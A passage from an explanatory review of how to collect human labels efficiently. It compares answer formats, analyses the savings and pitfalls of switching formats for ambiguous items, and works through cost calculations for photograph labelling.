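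The best format did not change as the program learned. The ratios between the information gained from different formats stayed roughly constant, so the researchers could choose one format at the start and vary only the words. However, the choice depended heavily on response times. Under different assumed times, the best format was a choice between two words, which is a good reason to time judges before choosing a format.

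The simulation probably makes ranking look better than it would be with real judges. Each simulated judge drew a score for every word from the spread of real people's ratings and answered from those scores, so ranking ten words caused no extra mistakes, but real judges may get careless. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, 83 participants remained for picking but only 63 for ranking.

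### Letting the judge decide how much to say

A form that accepts any number of labels adapts to each question without a pilot study. A judge who is sure marks only "leopard", while one who is unsure can mark three animals. The asker doesn't have to predict which photographs are difficult, and everyone uses the same form.

However, judges adapt their answers to their own doubt, not to disagreement in the group. If the group is divided but each judge is certain, every judge will mark one label, and the asker will learn no more than from asking for single labels. An asker who wants each judge to report the division has to ask what other people would choose.

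The number of marks also depends on effort and, as the threshold rule showed, on the bonus. A single mark may come from a confident judge or from one who wants to finish quickly.

### Switching when judges are likely to disagree

Chung and colleagues suggested changing the answer format from image to image according to expected disagreement, after finding that richer answers helped more with ambiguous faces. For each of their 40 faces, they measured how much closer each richer format came to the reference distribution than single labels did. They then regressed this gain on the reference's Gini coefficient, which is lower when opinion is more evenly divided.

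| Format | Extra gain when the Gini coefficient is 0.1 lower | Variation in gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sets, own view | 0.038 | 18% |
| Sets, others' choices | 0.073 | 39% |
| Rankings, own view | 0.060 | 39% |
| Rankings, others' choices | 0.085 | 53% |
| Tokens, own view | 0.068 | 41% |
| Tokens, others' choices | 0.066 | 35% |

All six relationships were statistically significant. The regression predicts that the gain from sets of others' choices will be about 0.15 larger for a face that divides the group evenly among three labels (a Gini coefficient of 0.4) than for one that divides it evenly between two (0.6). That difference is larger than the 0.11 by which the reference typically moved when the researchers resampled it.

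Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a single label leaves more room for improvement when opinion is divided. If everyone agrees about a face, a single label already matches the reference and no other format can do better. The regression shows that richer answers achieved some of the possible improvement, but not that people describe disagreement more skilfully when there is more of it.

These results support switching but do not test it, because each worker used only one format. The researchers measured ambiguity from 50 labels per face, which someone trying to save labels won't have. They also chose only very ambiguous images, so they had little evidence about clear ones, where switching to single labels would save time. Even so, single labels were significantly better than a richer format in only one of the 240 comparisons for individual faces, so the case for using them on some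 images rests on their speed.

To switch formats in practice, the asker needs to predict which questions people will disagree on. Chung and colleagues cite studies in which crowd workers and computers did this for certain tasks from the data alone. But the asker can't tell from such a prediction whether more questions would help.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in a review of active learning, where a program chooses which items people should label next, often those it is least certain about. Suppose an asker thinks the next label for each of two photographs is equally likely to be leopard or jaguar. For one photograph, she already knows that the group is evenly divided, so another label would teach her nothing about the group. For the other, she knows that everyone agrees but not on which animal, so one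 label would show which it is. A rule based only on uncertainty about the next label would treat the two photographs alike.

Gruber and colleagues describe a proposal by Baumler and colleagues to compare the program's uncertainty with predicted human disagreement and ask judges about the items where the two differ most. They also warn that real differences of opinion are hard to separate from mistakes. If judges disagree because some were careless, giving them a more demanding form could make the problem worse.

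### Experiments that changed the question

*Dynamically Switching between Synergistic Workflows for Crowdsourcing* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2021; first presented in 2012) is the closest thing to a direct test. It describes AgentHunt, a program that switches between workflows, or different ways of organising the work, during a task. In live experiments on Mechanical Turk, where workers produced training data for language software, AgentHunt reduced errors by up to 50% compared with previous methods, and the results were worth more after subtracting the cost.

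This is good evidence that changing the question can help, but the benefit doesn't necessarily come from some items needing richer answers. People may make different mistakes in two workflows, so answers from one can correct mistakes from the other even if both ask for a single label. Lin and colleagues also measured errors in the finished data. Someone who instead wants to know how opinion is divided would need a separate test.

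Another approach is to plan the order of formats in advance. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) considers a robot that learns what a person wants from demonstrations and from choices between options. Demonstrations give a broad picture, while choices can isolate one detail. The paper proves that if the robot picks the most informative questions, it learns at least as much by starting with demonstrations as it would with any other order. This is probably because the robot can then ask about what the demonstrations left unclear. The same reasoning favours asking human judges for quick, rough answers before detailed ones, but the proof covers only the order of two formats and doesn't show whether using both is better than using one.

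### What switching would save on 100 photographs

Suppose an asker wants group answer distributions for 100 photographs, of which 30 are ambiguous, and counts the time for one single label as one unit. Ten single labels for each photograph cost 1,000 units. In the experiment with faces, six sets of others' choices outperformed ten single labels in 21.4% less time, so collecting six sets for every photograph would cost 786 units. If the asker instead collects three single labels for every photograph and adds six sets only for the ambiguous ones, the cost is:

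(100 × 3) + (30 × 7.86) = 536 units

Chung and colleagues did not test whether three labels are enough to describe a clear photograph or identify an ambiguous one, so the number is an assumption. Suppose the group splits evenly between two labels on each ambiguous photograph and 90% to 10% between two labels on each clear one. The asker treats a photograph as ambiguous if its first three labels are not all the same.

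By chance, the three labels will match for 25% of the ambiguous photographs and differ for 27% of the clear ones. On average, the asker will miss 7.5 ambiguous photographs and collect unnecessary sets for 19 clear ones, which raises the total to 625 units. The table also shows the results of starting with five labels and of topping up ambiguous photographs to ten single labels.

| Plan | Cost with perfect sorting | Cost when sorting by disagreement | Ambiguous photographs missed |
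|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single labels for all | 1,000 | – | – |
| Six sets for all | 786 | – | – |
| Three single labels, then six sets if ambiguous | 536 | 625 | 7.5 |
| Three single labels, then seven more if ambiguous | 510 | 590 | 7.5 |
| Five single labels, then six sets if ambiguous | 736 | 946 | 1.9 |
| Five single labels, then five more if ambiguous | 650 | 784 | 1.9 |

With five initial labels, the asker misses fewer ambiguous photographs but also collects sets for 41% of the clear ones. The total cost is then higher than if the asker had collected sets for every photograph.

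Adding more single labels takes less effort than switching to sets in each case, because the initial labels count towards the ten. If the asker could combine the initial labels with the sets, the sets would have to supply only the remaining seven-tenths of the information, and the effort with three initial labels and perfect sorting would fall from 536 to 465 units. Without a good way to combine them, the reduction in effort comes entirely from spending less time on clear photographs, not from changing the format.

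### Collecting more answers instead of richer ones

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* describes a large project that varied the number of answers in this way to check the labels of objects in four well-known image collections. At least 11 people chose a class for each object, taking about two seconds each. Some objects then went through a second round of 11 answers, and those with at least one "can't solve" response went through a third. Judges chose one class each time, so only the number of answers changed, not the format.

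In Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, 92% of objects needed only the first 11 answers, compared with 50% in COCO, which shows everyday scenes. Between 0.25% and 2.6% of objects reached 44 answers, depending on the collection. These counts reflect more than ambiguity, because the researchers also combined the answers when two boxes turned out to mark the same object. Objects in COCO received about 17 answers on average, so collecting 44 for every object would have taken more than two and a half times as many answers.

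*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* also reports that judges took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per answer for objects that stopped at 11 answers, but 2.3 to 2.6 seconds for those that reached 44, so the estimate of time saved may need adjusting. If ambiguous photographs take 1.5 times as long in every format, switching formats with perfect sorting takes 23% less time than collecting sets for every photograph, rather than 32% less.

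### The costs of mixing formats

Judges have to learn each format they use. In the experiment with faces, workers read instructions and passed a quiz before labelling only five images, so a second format could have added a lot to the work. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had participants pick and rank words, but in separate blocks of 20 questions, so their study doesn't show how people would cope if the format kept changing. An asker could give the ambiguous items to different judges, but it would then be hard to tell whether differences in the answers came from the format or the people.

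The form may also influence the answer. A judge who sees a detailed form only for difficult photographs may take it as a sign that several labels must be plausible. A related effect appeared in the object-detection study. In some collections, judges chose a class more often when it was proposed to them, but in KITTI, another collection of street scenes, the effect was weak or absent. A statistical correction removed at most about half of the bias. An asker can't safely assume that answers from two forms will match after a simple conversion.

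Stopping early creates another bias. In the plan with three initial labels, every photograph that receives no further answers has three identical labels. Unless the asker corrects for this, the data will show 100% agreement on these photographs, even where 10% of the group would disagree. The 7.5 missed photographs will look unanimous even though the group is evenly split on them. Adding more photographs won't remove this error, because the error always makes the group look more united than it is.

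Changing formats can also create false trends in a survey that runs for years. In the American survey of inflation expectations, the midpoint method gave an average 1.2 points higher than bins. If a survey switched from bins to the midpoint method when people became less certain, expected inflation could appear to rise by that much with no change in anyone's forecast. Researchers could measure the gap by keeping a random group of respondents on the old format, but that would reduce the savings.

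### When switching is worthwhile

Switching saves the most effort when few questions need a detailed answer and the asker can identify them easily. With three initial labels, switching takes less effort than collecting sets for every photograph only if fewer than 62% of photographs go on to the second stage. With five, the limit is 36%. An asker who could identify every ambiguous photograph in advance would need initial labels only for the clear ones, which would reduce the effort to 446 units. A computer prediction might help if it is accurate and easy to make.

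Even then, a richer format has to be better than collecting more answers in the simple one. If the target is a group answer distribution and judges are plentiful, extra single labels may be enough, without a second form. The argument for switching is stronger when judges are scarce, as with doctors reading unusual scans, or when the asker wants to know how sure one judge is. Giving the same label every time doesn't show how sure the judge is.
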